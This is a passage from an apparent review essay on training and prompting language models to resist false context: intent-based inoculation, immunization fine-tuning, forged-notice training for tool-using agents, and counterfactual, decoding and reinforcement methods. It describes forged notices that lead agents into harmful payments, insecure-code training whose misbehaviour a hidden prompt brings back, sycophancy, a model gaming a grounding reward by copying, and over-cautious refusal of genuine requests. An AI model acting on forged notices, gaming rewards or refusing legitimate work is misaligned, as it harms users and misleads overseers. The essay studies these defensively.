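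Their method, intent-based inoculation, has two steps. The model first decides whether each of the five aims is present in the text and gives its reasons. It then receives a warning that the text may hide malicious intent, along with its own analysis, and judges whether the text is disinformation. Because the model analyses the same text it then judges, the method is closer to a forewarning combined with a technique briefing. The researchers call the analysis refutational preemption, although it does not refute a weakened example in advance. The study did not test the warning and the analysis separately.

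The table shows F1 on English texts, averaged over three ordinary prompts and over versions of the same prompts with the intent analysis added.

| Model | Articles: ordinary prompts | With intent analysis | Posts: ordinary prompts | With intent analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.767 | 0.844 | 0.692 | 0.754 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.728 | 0.780 | 0.665 | 0.716 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.722 | 0.800 | 0.695 | 0.695 |
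| Gemma 3 27B | 0.699 | 0.806 | 0.654 | 0.714 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.741 | 0.796 | 0.725 | 0.719 |

Across all the English texts, F1 rose from 0.716 to 0.778, about the same increase as in the example of the more suspicious model. The study does not report how often models flagged credible texts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from getting better at telling misinformation from credible texts. Every model improved on articles, but the results for short posts were mixed. Gemma's improvement on posts came entirely from one ordinary prompt that had worked unusually badly.

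The gains were larger in other languages:

| Language | Ordinary prompts | With intent analysis |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.794 | 0.911 |
| Spanish | 0.683 | 0.828 |
| Estonian | 0.716 | 0.892 |
| French | 0.611 | 0.749 |
| Polish | 0.709 | 0.846 |
| Russian | 0.619 | 0.735 |

The subject may explain part of the difference. All these texts came from a database of pro-Kremlin disinformation, which often has the aims the models were told to look for, such as weakening alliances. The average F1 also rose more on English articles from the same database, from about 0.75 to 0.86, than on English texts overall.

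The models' analyses did not have to be very accurate to help. In a separate test on MALINT, Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the five models, scored only 0.57 on a version of F1 when it had to identify all of an article's aims at once. Perhaps asking the models to look for a motive made them read the text more critically, even when they got the motive wrong.

### Detecting a falsehood and resisting it

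In all these tests, the prompt asked the model to judge a claim or a text. That is useful for screening posts, but resisting false context during another task is different. Someone who asks for a summary or a recommendation usually doesn't ask whether the source is true, so the model has to raise the question itself. Llama-3.1-70B often failed to do this with false premises that it could have recognised.

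False context may also contain no persuasion. A reference text that gives a dose of 45 mg instead of 30 mg doesn't appeal to fear or hint at a conspiracy, so a briefing on persuasion techniques does little to help a model detect the error. In *PCoT*, the average F1 for detecting disinformation was 0.847 for texts in which the models had found persuasion and 0.392 for the rest. Disinformation was rarer in the second group, which alone lowers F1, but Modzelewski and colleagues also conclude that fact-checking matters more for such texts.

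A developer can add detection as a separate step. Guo, Xu and Ritter had models first decide whether a user's question contained misinformation, then added a warning to the system prompt if it did. This improved GPT-4's results by 13.4%, and the models still handled questions with true premises reasonably well. But more than half of the responses to false premises still reinforced the falsehood or failed to correct it properly.

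Telling a model to correct errors while it works on a problem has similar limits. *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested models on questions they could answer correctly without misinformation. The instruction helped five models, but they remained 10% to 72% less accurate than without misinformation. In one case, it raised the share of responses that attempted a correction from 2.25% to 51.5%, but most of the corrections were wrong and accuracy fell from 46.75% to 39.25%.

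Asking a model directly can also overstate how much a falsehood affects its decisions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents and then used their factual answers in a card game. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, they made the choice that matched the falsehood only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents. Later training on the truth corrected their answers but not the decisions based on them. The models learned these falsehoods in training, not from context, but the mismatch is another reason to test a technique briefing on the task the model will perform.

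## Fine-tuning on labelled falsehoods

A warning or lesson protects a model only while it is in the prompt. Model immunization is meant to give lasting protection by fine-tuning the model on labelled and corrected falsehoods, which changes its weights. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposed the method and based it on vaccination.

Their first training set included the claim "COVID-19 vaccines implant microchips". A developer could pair it with the reply that the vaccines contain no microchips and that the story is a debunked conspiracy theory. Training on this pair adjusts the model's weights to make the correction a more likely reply to the claim. The pair resembles a refuted example, but the model is trained to write the rebuttal instead of being given it to read, and the pair contains no warning about later attacks.

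### Quarantine, labels, dose and diversity

Developers first collect claims that fact-checkers have found false. They can add falsehoods written by a language model to cover subjects that the collection misses. They quarantine all of these claims from the ordinary training data so that none enters training as a fact. Reviewers then check each claim, attach the label and the correction, and record its source.

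The dose is the share of the fine-tuning text that comes from this store. Raza and colleagues recommend 5% to 10%, with accurate material making up the rest. They keep the dose small partly because a model could become oversensitive and reject true claims that resemble the false ones.

Diversity means covering many subjects and many ways of presenting a falsehood. The 2026 version of *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* lists six patterns to cover, including vague attributions such as "some experts believe", citations of studies that do not exist, and questions that presuppose a falsehood, such as asking when the government admitted a cover-up. Training on these patterns resembles a technique briefing, except that the model has to learn them from examples.

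A fixed collection cannot include falsehoods that appear later, so Raza and colleagues suggest "booster shots", further rounds of training on new claims, which they compare to yearly flu vaccine updates. Psychological inoculation boosters for people differ in that they mostly repeat an old lesson before it fades.

### Results on small models

In the first test, which was very small, Raza and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an old model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 500 false claims and some accurate questions and answers. On 100 questions involving misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 60% to 78%. Raza and colleagues report an absolute gain of nearly 30%, but the gain is 18 percentage points, or 30% of the starting value. Accuracy on 100 ordinary questions barely changed, falling from 85% to 84%. Some of the gain may come from memorised corrections, since one of the article's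 sample questions is whether COVID-19 vaccines implant microchips.

The 2026 version reports results for four larger but still small models, all with a 5% dose. The table gives the share of false claims that each model rejected and its score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| Model | False claims rejected: before | After | TruthfulQA: before | After |
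|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 41.5% | 68.0% | 38.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 43.0% | 74.5% | 35.1% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.5% | 79.0% | 42.3% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 51.0% | 82.5% | 44.7% | 58.2% |
| Average | 45.8% | 76.0% | 40.1% | 52.5% |

The researchers also varied the dose for Mistral and measured its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, to see whether the model lost general knowledge.

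| Dose | False claims rejected | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 42.3% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 64.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| 5% | 79.0% | 55.8% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 83.5% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 85.0% | 56.8% | 55.2% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 5%, and the loss on MMLU is small until the dose reaches 20%. At that dose, the score is 3.2 points lower than the untrained model's. The accompanying text gives the loss as 1.9 points, but that is the drop from the 10% dose.

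Protection partly carried over to new subjects. Training only on health claims gave rejection rates of 84.2% for health, 68.5% for science and 61.8% for politics. The 2026 version does not give each subject's rate before training. If the politics rate before training was near the overall average of 45.8%, health training raised it by about 16 points.

These results do not show whether the models became better at telling true claims from false ones, because they include no rejection rate for true claims. Before training, the four models accepted 54.2% of false claims. If they also accepted 90% of true claims, their d′ was about 1.18. If training only made them more suspicious, with d′ unchanged, then by the time they accepted 24% of false claims they would accept about 68% of true ones. The table of results would look the same, but the models would now reject almost a third of true claims.

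The other two tests might not reveal such a change. On MMLU a model must choose one of the listed answers, so a general reluctance to accept claims might not lower its score. TruthfulQA requires some knowledge of what is true, and the 12.4-point average gain is the best sign that the models improved. But its questions target popular misconceptions, so a habit of contradicting popular beliefs would also raise scores. When the dose for Mistral rose from 10% to 20%, the model rejected slightly more false claims while its TruthfulQA score slipped. A growing tendency to reject claims, true or false, would produce this pattern, although the differences are small enough to be chance.

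It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the falsehoods. The "no dose" row repeats the original Mistral model's scores, so it does not show the effect of fine-tuning on accurate material alone. Scores did rise from one dose to the next, which suggests that the false claims contributed to the improvement.

### Training on false notices and genuine requests

Kanaan and colleagues ran a fine-tuning experiment that measures how much the training impairs legitimate work. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 249 generated false notices and 249 genuine ones. The target response to each false notice was to take no action and tell the user that the message showed signs of being false or a scam. For each genuine notice, it was to take the action the user had requested. Of the genuine requests, 67 were for payments, so a model could not fit the training data by refusing every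 payment.

The researchers trained a control version of each model with the same budget but on genuine examples only. They tested all versions on the same 204 real attacks and 203 genuine requests as before, with and without the question about the message's credibility. In the table, the figures for trained models are averages over three training runs, and the figures for untrained models come from a single run.

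| Model and training | Harmful: with rating question | Harmful: without it | Legitimate: with rating question | Legitimate: without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.775 | 0.922 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Llama, genuine examples only | 0.972 | 0.979 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Llama, false and genuine examples | 0.273 | 0.709 | 0.966 | 0.993 |
| Gemma, untrained | 0.868 | 0.936 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
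| Gemma, genuine examples only | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Gemma, false and genuine examples | 0.155 | 0.438 | 0.839 | 0.990 |

With the rating question, the trained Llama acted on about 56 of the 204 attacks, down from 158, and completed only about two fewer of the 203 genuine requests. Gemma's harmful actions fell further, from about 177 to 32, but it also completed about 28 fewer genuine requests. Kanaan and colleagues call the training effective for Llama and "protective but costly" for Gemma.

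Both models became more selective. The rates imply that d′ rose from about 1.20 to 2.43 for Llama and from 0.84 to 2.01 for Gemma. Without the rating question, it rose from 0.54 to 1.91 for Llama and from 0.44 to 2.48 for Gemma. These values are rough because the models completed nearly all the genuine requests, and at such high rates a few cases change d′ considerably. Completing three more of 203 requests would raise a rate from 0.975 to 0.990 and d′ by almost 0.4. Still, a general reluctance to act cannot explain the result, because harmful actions fell much more than legitimate ones.

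The rating question mainly made the trained Gemma more cautious. It prevented about 58 harmful actions but also about 31 legitimate ones, whereas it had prevented no legitimate actions by the untrained Gemma. The question appeared in the test but not in the training examples.

The test without the rating question is the more realistic of the two, but Llama's protection in it is uncertain. Harmful actions were on average 27 points less common than in the control version. The three training runs differed widely, however, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 62-point reduction to an 8-point increase. A developer who trained the model once might get strong protection or almost none.

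Adding a prebunk to the trained models' prompt further reduced the rate of harmful actions, to 0.129 for Llama and 0.074 for Gemma. But the rate of legitimate actions also fell, to 0.760 and 0.716, and Kanaan and colleagues advise against the combination. By the same rough calculation, d′ fell to about 1.84 for Llama and stayed at about 2.02 for Gemma. The prebunk therefore made the trained models more cautious but no better at distinguishing harmful actions from legitimate ones.

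Training on generated notices also helped the models resist attacks written by people. However, the tests used the same four tools as the training, and the researchers did not check whether the models lost other abilities. About three-quarters of the false training notices concerned consumer finance and technology, or disasters and health scams. Many real attacks are similar scams, but protection might be weaker against notices about logistics, such as a false room change or closing date.

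### What later training can undo

Training on genuine examples alone made the models more vulnerable. With the rating question, Llama's harmful actions rose from 0.775 to 0.972 and Gemma's from 0.868 to 0.987. Every training example showed the model doing what a user asked. Kanaan and colleagues cite Hahm and colleagues (2026), who found that fine-tuning models on harmless tool-use tasks made them more likely to carry out harmful ones.

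The same training nearly cancelled the benefit of the rating question. In Llama without this training, the question lowered harmful actions by almost 15 percentage points, but in the version trained on genuine examples it lowered them by less than one. So a prompt-based measure can stop working after a company fine-tunes the model for its own tasks.

It also affects how to read the main result. Kanaan and colleagues report reductions of 70 points for Llama and 83 for Gemma relative to the control versions, which shows what the false notices added to the training. Relative to the untrained models, the reductions are about 50 and 71 points, which is what a developer would gain over leaving the model alone.

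Later training might therefore undo immunization, much as forgetting weakens an inoculation in people. A model does not forget over time, however, so new examples would have to change the weights that produce the refusals. The experiment makes this plausible but does not test it, because the researchers trained the control versions from the original models and never retrained an immunized one. Tian and Rizoiu's results also suggest that the loss could be uneven, since later training on the truth corrected their models' factual answers but not the decisions based on them.

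Raza and colleagues propose using only vetted, reliable data for any training after immunization. This would keep new falsehoods out, but the control versions became more vulnerable even when trained on entirely genuine data. A developer could instead include some false notices and refusals in every later round of training, and repeat the tests on attacks and genuine requests after each update. Nobody has shown how many such examples a model would need.

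### Learning from falsehoods without absorbing them

One objection to immunization is that a model might learn the falsehoods. Raza and colleagues answer that the labels and corrections prevent this, but Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that labels alone often don't. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on thousands of synthetic documents that treated a false claim as true, then checked whether the model's answers agreed with the claim. In some versions, each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer notice also pointed out which parts were false.

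The notices weakened the model's acceptance of blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The model absorbed the claims even though it easily identified the documents as false when asked directly.

The finding does not refute immunization, because the training signal was different. Slocum and colleagues trained the model to predict the false text. Raza and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL to produce the correction when given the claim, and Kanaan and colleagues trained only on the model's replies, not on the notices. Training on the correction probably matters more than labelling the text as false.

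Models can learn what a label means, but this may only partly stop them from absorbing statements labelled false. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) used random strings of letters as labels. One string always marked true statements about who an alias referred to, and another marked false ones. After learning this from related questions, the model absorbed new statements with the "true" string more than those with the "false" string. The difference was small, and the model still absorbed some of the statements marked as false.

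In their commentary *Large language models need immunisation to protect against misinformation* (2026), van der Linden and Kyrychenko propose training a model to state a falsehood, such as the microchip myth, when instructed to, whereas Raza and colleagues train their model to correct it. According to HealthExec, van der Linden and Kyrychenko expect their approach to make a model more likely to push back on false claims when it is later told to be helpful.

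The closest evidence for their idea comes from another test by Slocum and colleagues. They trained the model on synthetic chats, with a system prompt that labelled a set of claims false but instructed the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer gave answers based on those claims, even the plausible ones. An instruction to pretend can therefore keep a model from absorbing falsehoods. But van der Linden and Kyrychenko predict that the model will reject falsehoods better than it did before training, and this test does not show that.

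Their method borrows from inoculation prompting, which is usually meant to keep a model from learning bad habits from flawed training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on answers in Spanish and capital letters while telling them to speak Spanish. Without that instruction, the models answered in English but often kept the capitals. Inoculation by fine-tuning, which Liu, Schwartz and Smith introduced in 2019, gives a model a few examples from a test it fails, to find out whether the model has a lasting weakness or had just never seen such questions. Neither method was designed to help a model resist false context.

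Inoculation prompting has had some success in reducing sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a claim because the user made it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Gemma 2B on maths conversations in which the user was always right, and the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Telling the model during training that the user was correct reduced this side effect. The wording mattered a great deal, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

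Wichers and colleagues also found that instructions generally worked better when they produced the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training. This could be a problem for health misinformation, because many models refuse to give harmful advice. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), instructions meant to produce bad medical advice and other harmful behaviour often failed, perhaps because the models refused. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" produced more of the broader harmful behaviour.

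A model may also keep the unwanted behaviour and show it when a prompt triggers it. Training on insecure code can make models harmful in unrelated conversations. Tan and colleagues trained models on such code, using an instruction to be malicious as the inoculation. The models then behaved much better under ordinary prompts, but the system prompt "You write insecure code", which was never used in training, could still bring out the broader harmful behaviour. A model trained to produce health misinformation on request might likewise produce it if a document in its context contained a similar request.

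## Training a model to follow or reject its context

Machine learning researchers have developed methods for handling conflicts between a model's memory and its context, separately from research on inoculation. Their goals differ. "Counterfactual" training usually teaches a model to follow a passage that contradicts its memory, whereas a model with "counterfactual robustness" notices the passage's error and corrects it.

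Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, ask which country borders both Belarus and Romania. The answer is Ukraine, but they replaced "Ukraine" with "Brazil" in the accompanying passage and trained their model to give "Brazil" as its answer based on the passage. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, would count that answer as a failure, because their test requires the model to state that the documents contain factual errors and then give the correct answer, "Ukraine".

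Both goals are useful. A company that supplies this month's price list wants the model to use it, even if the model learned last year's prices in training. A model that reads arbitrary web pages needs to catch their errors.

Chen and colleagues built their test from questions that ChatGPT could answer without documents, then changed the answers in the documents by hand. Their prompt warns that documents may contain errors, so the scores measure how models behave after a forewarning. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) reports that, with this setup, GPT-3.5 detected 7% of the errors and GPT-4o-mini 77%. The rates rose to 95% and 100% when the models combined their own knowledge with a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) built from the documents. But because every case in this test contains an error, a model that always announced one and answered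 from memory could score just as well.

### Training on swapped names

Longpre and colleagues, who used swapped names to test how often models keep to their memory, also used them for training. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take a question whose answer is a name, with a passage that contains the answer.
2. Replace the name throughout the passage with another of the same type.
3. Train the model to give the new name as the answer.

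Aharoni and colleagues applied this to T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, training it on 30,653 altered passages and 85,540 original ones. Adding the altered passages raised accuracy on altered test passages from 66.8% to 79.6%, while accuracy on original ones stayed at about 80%. The model became better at reading the passage it was given but also easier to mislead, since a "correct" answer about an altered passage means accepting a false claim.

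Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, added training passages that do not answer the question. Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning, trains a model to follow a relevant passage even when it contradicts the model's memory, and to answer from memory when the passage is irrelevant.

| Context | Target answer | Added label |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant and correct | The correct answer | From context |
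| Relevant, with the answer swapped | The swapped answer | From context |
| Irrelevant | The original model's answer from memory | Irrelevant context |
| None | The original model's answer from memory | Empty context |

A passage counts as relevant only if it implies an answer, so a passage on the right subject can still be irrelevant. For irrelevant passages, the model learns to repeat its own earlier answer, even if that answer was wrong. The usual alternative is to always use the true answer as the target, but then the model often has to produce facts that are not in the passage, which teaches it to ignore passages.

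Li and colleagues found this in PaLM 62B, another Google model. After the usual training, it followed only 15% of altered passages about well-known facts. Using the targets shown above for irrelevant passages raised this to 33%, and leaving out the dataset with the most mislabelled passages raised it to 52%. None of these versions was trained on swapped answers.

After training that included swapped answers, the largest PaLM model followed altered passages 24 times as often as after the usual training, and it was six times as good at not taking answers from irrelevant passages. Li and colleagues call the second ability robustness, but it does not cover relevant passages that are false. A model trained this way would probably repeat the figure from a page that wrongly gives the maximum olanzapine dose as 45 mg, because the page is relevant.

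The models hardly absorbed the falsehoods. Without a passage, the largest PaLM model gave the swapped answer to 0.7% of the training questions, compared with 0.6% before training. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a model came to treat many of the false documents it was trained on as true. The results may differ because Li and colleagues always trained the false answer with a supporting passage, so the models could learn to read the answer off the passage without storing it as a fact.

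### Giving two answers

A model can avoid choosing between memory and context by reporting both. Aharoni and colleagues trained T5 to give a contextual answer followed by a parametric one. For the altered passage, the contextual answer is "Brazil" and the parametric answer is "Ukraine". If the passage is missing or random, the contextual answer should be "unanswerable" and the parametric answer should still be "Ukraine". For the olanzapine question, such a model might report 45 mg from the document and 20 mg from memory, which would flag the conflict.

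The model rarely gave two different answers for altered passages unless its training included the examples with missing and random passages. Without those examples, its two answers were identical for 92% of altered passages. Adding them cut that figure to 18%, and the contextual answer then matched the altered passage 85% of the time.

When a model gives one answer based on the context and a different one meant to come from memory, the context may still have influenced the second. Aharoni and colleagues asked about a man on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, and the model's answer from memory was Scott Disick with the original passage and Kanye West with an altered one. Both men appeared on the show, but an answer from memory should not depend on the passage. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in its own method, which asks the model for its own answer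 with the document already in view. Asking in a separate prompt avoids the problem but takes an extra request.

### Weighing memory against the document

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, want a model to answer correctly whether or not its context is correct, which they call situated faithfulness. They tested each question twice, once with a correct passage and once with a wrong one. GPT-4o wrote many of the wrong passages, but one set came from Reddit posts containing factual mistakes.

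Their simplest method warns the model that the passage may be wrong and places the passage after the question. In a second method, the model answers once from memory and once from the passage, then reasons about which answer to trust. Instead of reasoning, a third method uses the answer from memory if the model's confidence in it exceeds a threshold, and the passage's answer otherwise.

The smaller Llama-3-8B reasoned poorly about such conflicts, so the researchers also trained it. They told the model which answer was right and had it argue for that answer, then told it the opposite and had it argue again. They then used direct preference optimisation to make the model more likely to produce the first argument than the second. The table gives accuracy averaged over six sets of questions.

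| Method | GPT-4o mini: correct passage | Wrong passage | Llama-3-8B: correct passage | Wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 93% | 10% | 92% | 10% |
| Warning | 92% | 46% | 86% | 25% |
| Reasoning about two answers | 87% | 52% | 80% | 27% |
| Confidence rule | 81% | 52% | 74% | 43% |
| Preference training | not tested | not tested | 82% | 42% |

Without any passage, GPT-4o mini answered 59% of the questions correctly and Llama 47%. These figures are roughly the most each model can score with wrong passages, because those passages cannot supply knowledge it lacks. With their best methods, both models came fairly close to these limits.

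Every method also lost some accuracy on correct passages, so whether it helps overall depends on how many passages are wrong. For GPT-4o mini, reasoning about two answers gained about 42 points on wrong passages and lost about 6 on correct ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 13% of passages are wrong. The threshold is about 5% for the warning and about 23% for Llama's preference training. Augenstein reports that retrieved text rarely contradicts what a model has learned, so some real systems may retrieve too few wrong passages for these methods to help.

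### Adjusting the choice of each token

Decoding methods leave the model's weights alone and change how it picks each token. They compute the probabilities of the next token twice, with and without the passage, and combine them. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show that four well-known methods fit one formula, which for two competing answers gives

odds = (odds from memory)^(1−τ) × (odds with the passage)^τ

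At τ = 0 the model answers from memory, and at τ = 1 it answers as it normally would with the passage. Values above 1 exaggerate the change the passage caused. Context-aware decoding, introduced by Shi and colleagues, uses a fixed τ above 1.

Suppose a model favours Ukraine over Brazil by 9 to 1 without the passage, but favours Brazil by 3 to 1 with it. At τ = 1.5, the odds for Ukraine are 9^(−0.5) × (1/3)^1.5, or about 1 to 16, so the method has made the error much more likely. At τ = 0.5, the odds favour Ukraine by about 1.7 to 1. The preferred answer switches from Ukraine to Brazil as τ rises past 2/3. If the passage had been right and the model's memory wrong, the higher setting would have helped, so no fixed value works in both cases.

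Jiang and colleagues therefore choose τ separately for each token. If the model's most probable token has a higher probability with the passage than without it, their method strengthens the passage's influence. Otherwise, the method weakens it. They tested models from four families on facts that each model could reliably recall. When the passage was wrong, their method gave the right answer 16% to 33% of the time, compared with less than 6% for earlier methods. It did not lose accuracy when the passage was correct.

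At least two-thirds of the answers are still wrong, even though the models knew the facts. The method relies on the model's confidence, which a fluent falsehood can raise as easily as a true passage can. When that happens, the method would strengthen the falsehood.

Many other decoding methods assume that the passage is right. The method in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) gives the passage more weight only when it predicts a conflict between the passage and the model's memory. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) lists more than a dozen variations on this kind of decoding, including some that let the model decline to answer.

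### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for correct answers without specifying when it should trust the passage. GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model write a group of answers to one prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every answer repeats the passage's error, all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

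Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this limit in a puzzle game with small models. A key normally opens a chest 80% of the time, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If locks change with probability ν, an ideal player who has seen the key fail k times believes that this one has changed with probability

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

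For ν = 5%, this is 21% after one failure and 57% after two, so the player should try the key twice and then switch. Reinforcement learning moved the models towards this strategy. Their probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two.

But when at most one in 232 relevant decisions in the original training games showed the switch, none of the 90 training runs learned it, and the models became less likely to switch. A run had an even chance of success if about 35 groups were expected to contain a winning switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs succeeded. A model should let the evidence override its memory in this game, but do the reverse when it faces a false passage. In both cases, the model has to try the right response before training can reward it.

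*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) presents Knowledgeable-R1, a method in which the model answers each question both with and without the passage. Training treats the answer given without the passage, which comes from the model's memory, as if the model had given it with the passage present, and rewards it if it is correct. The method also reduces the penalty for wrong answers from memory, so that the model does not stop relying on memory just because passages usually help.

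The training data had equal numbers of correct and wrong passages. The table shows accuracy averaged over three types of question. The questions with correct passages and the questions with wrong passages came from separate sets, so the first row has a figure for each set.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: correct passage | Wrong passage | Llama-3.1-8B: correct passage | Wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
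| Untrained, passage removed | 28% | 28% | 32% | 32% |
| Untrained, with passage | 69% | 11% | 68% | 21% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 75% | 23% | 75% | 38% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 78% | 24% | 80% | 39% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77% | 37% | 78% | 47% |

Knowledgeable-R1 scored 13 and 8 points higher than ordinary GRPO when the passages were wrong, and one or two points lower when they were correct. On questions that Qwen could answer from memory, its accuracy with wrong passages was 78%, compared with 56% under GRPO. It also outperformed GRPO on wrong passages when 99% of the training passages were correct, so it does not need many wrong passages in training.

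The trained models did better with wrong passages than the untrained models did with no passage, so training must have done more than teach them to keep their original answers. The method also rewards correct answers without a passage, which may have improved the models' recall. The wrong passages may also have contained useful clues.

### Ignoring context and overfitting to it

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) describes two opposite failures: context-ignoring, where a model answers from memory when it should use the context, and context-overfitting, where it follows the context even when it is irrelevant to the question. The paper tests for both with hypothetical questions, such as which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer, the model has to accept the premise about Paris and still remember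 which city the tower is in.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 did well on yes-or-no questions about causes when the premise agreed with what they had learned in training. When the premise contradicted it, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples barely improved its accuracy on these contradictory premises, although it raised accuracy to about 90% on premises that added new information. The questions may explain part of the poor result. For example, a careful reader might also hesitate if told that heavy rain makes deserts expand and then asked whether rain therefore promotes the growth of cacti.

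The researchers found a clearer problem in small models that they trained from scratch on invented facts. Fine-tuning on hypothetical questions quickly taught these models to repeat the last name in the premise. This shortcut gives the right answer, Italy, to the Eiffel Tower question, but it fails if the premise moves New York to Canada, which doesn't change where the tower is. The models never did well on irrelevant premises, although these made up a third of the fine-tuning examples.

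Fine-tuning does not always do such damage. The same models easily learned to write out the steps between known facts, reaching 100% accuracy. Yamin and colleagues suggest that learning to override memory may suppress a model's stored knowledge. When they mixed hypothetical questions into the original training instead, the models came close to 100% on all three types of question. It is unclear how far this remedy applies, because these models were tiny and developers of large models can rarely repeat the original training.

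Rewarding a model for staying close to its sources can also cause overfitting. In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B earned nearly the maximum reward by copying from its documents and writing very little. Its average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and its score for including the correct answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with their further-trained versions and found that even training that does not target these conflicts can shift a model towards memory or context. Developers therefore need to measure both failures again after any further training.

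### When several documents disagree

With several documents, a model can also consider how many support each answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model's memory is right 90% of the time and each document is right 80% of the time. If one document contradicts the model's memory, the odds still favour memory by 9 to 4. If a second document independently agrees with the first, the odds favour the documents by 16 to 9. If the second document copied the first, it adds no evidence and the model should still trust its memory.

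Counting therefore works only to the extent that the documents' errors are independent. But websites copy one another, and an attacker can publish the same claim many times. Models do not seem to account for this, since Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could make them favour a less credible source.

*RbFT* (2025) includes the worst case in its training data, where every retrieved document supports the same wrong answer. One model invents the answer and rewrites the documents to support it, so only the trained model's memory or an outside source can reveal the error. *Why So Gullible?* (2023) mixes correct and altered documents, so agreement among them can still help. Its method changes only answers such as names, dates and numbers, so it does not cover errors in explanations or advice. This restriction ruled out about half the documents in one collection.

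Many retrieved documents support no answer, so a count of documents has to leave them out. In tests by Chen and colleagues, ChatGPT's accuracy on English questions fell from 96% to 76% when four-fifths of the documents did not contain the answer, even though none of those documents had been falsified.

Training a model to fall back on its memory adds little when the documents already include the right answer. When the documents contained evidence for both the right answer and a wrong one, Qwen scored 76.3% after Knowledgeable-R1 training and 75.3% after ordinary GRPO, while Llama scored 73.7% and 76.6%. The paper's text says that Knowledgeable-R1 did best on both models, but its results table shows GRPO ahead on Llama. The paper does not test whether the outcome changes when four of five documents are wrong instead of one.

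### Matched passages and forms of deception

Huang and colleagues tested each question with both a correct and a wrong passage, so a model could not pass by distrusting everything. Inoculation studies rarely match true and false items this closely. Kanaan and colleagues paired each false notice with a legitimate one, but the requests in the two notices differed. Raza and colleagues did not report how often their immunized models rejected true claims.

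Developers can also build the matching into training. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one passage that is sufficient to answer it and one that is not. The reward discourages both answering without enough support and declining to answer when the support is there.

Most of these methods, however, don't teach a model what deception looks like. The sentence about Brazil's borders reads just like the original sentence about Ukraine, so the model can find the error only by checking its memory. That doesn't help with a forged notice about a locked bank account, because the model has no memory of the account. It has to rely instead on the signs that inoculation teaches, such as false urgency or a request for a one-time code.

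A training set could combine the two approaches by pairing each forged notice with a genuine one from the same bank about the same account. Some of the genuine notices should be urgent, because real fraud alerts often are, and a model that learned to reject every urgent message would reject them too.

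## Resisting false premises and still accepting correction

A model that learns to resist contradiction from users will also reject some accurate corrections. Some users who contradict a model are mistaken, but others are reporting recent news or details of their own lives that are missing from its training data.

### What a user can settle

A user is the best available source on such things as which floor she lives on, whether she likes coriander and whether she wants a letter in plain English. She can still be wrong about herself. For example, she may say her blood pressure is normal when she hasn't had it measured for years. If the answer depends on her blood pressure, the model can ask when it was last measured, but it has no grounds for contradicting her.

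Users can also choose a false premise on purpose. If a novelist wants Brazil to border Belarus, or a student asks what would follow if light travelled at half its speed, the model has nothing to correct. The premise only holds within the story or the hypothesis. A character may take 45 mg of olanzapine, but if the writer then asks how much to take themselves tonight, the model should use the real maximum dose.

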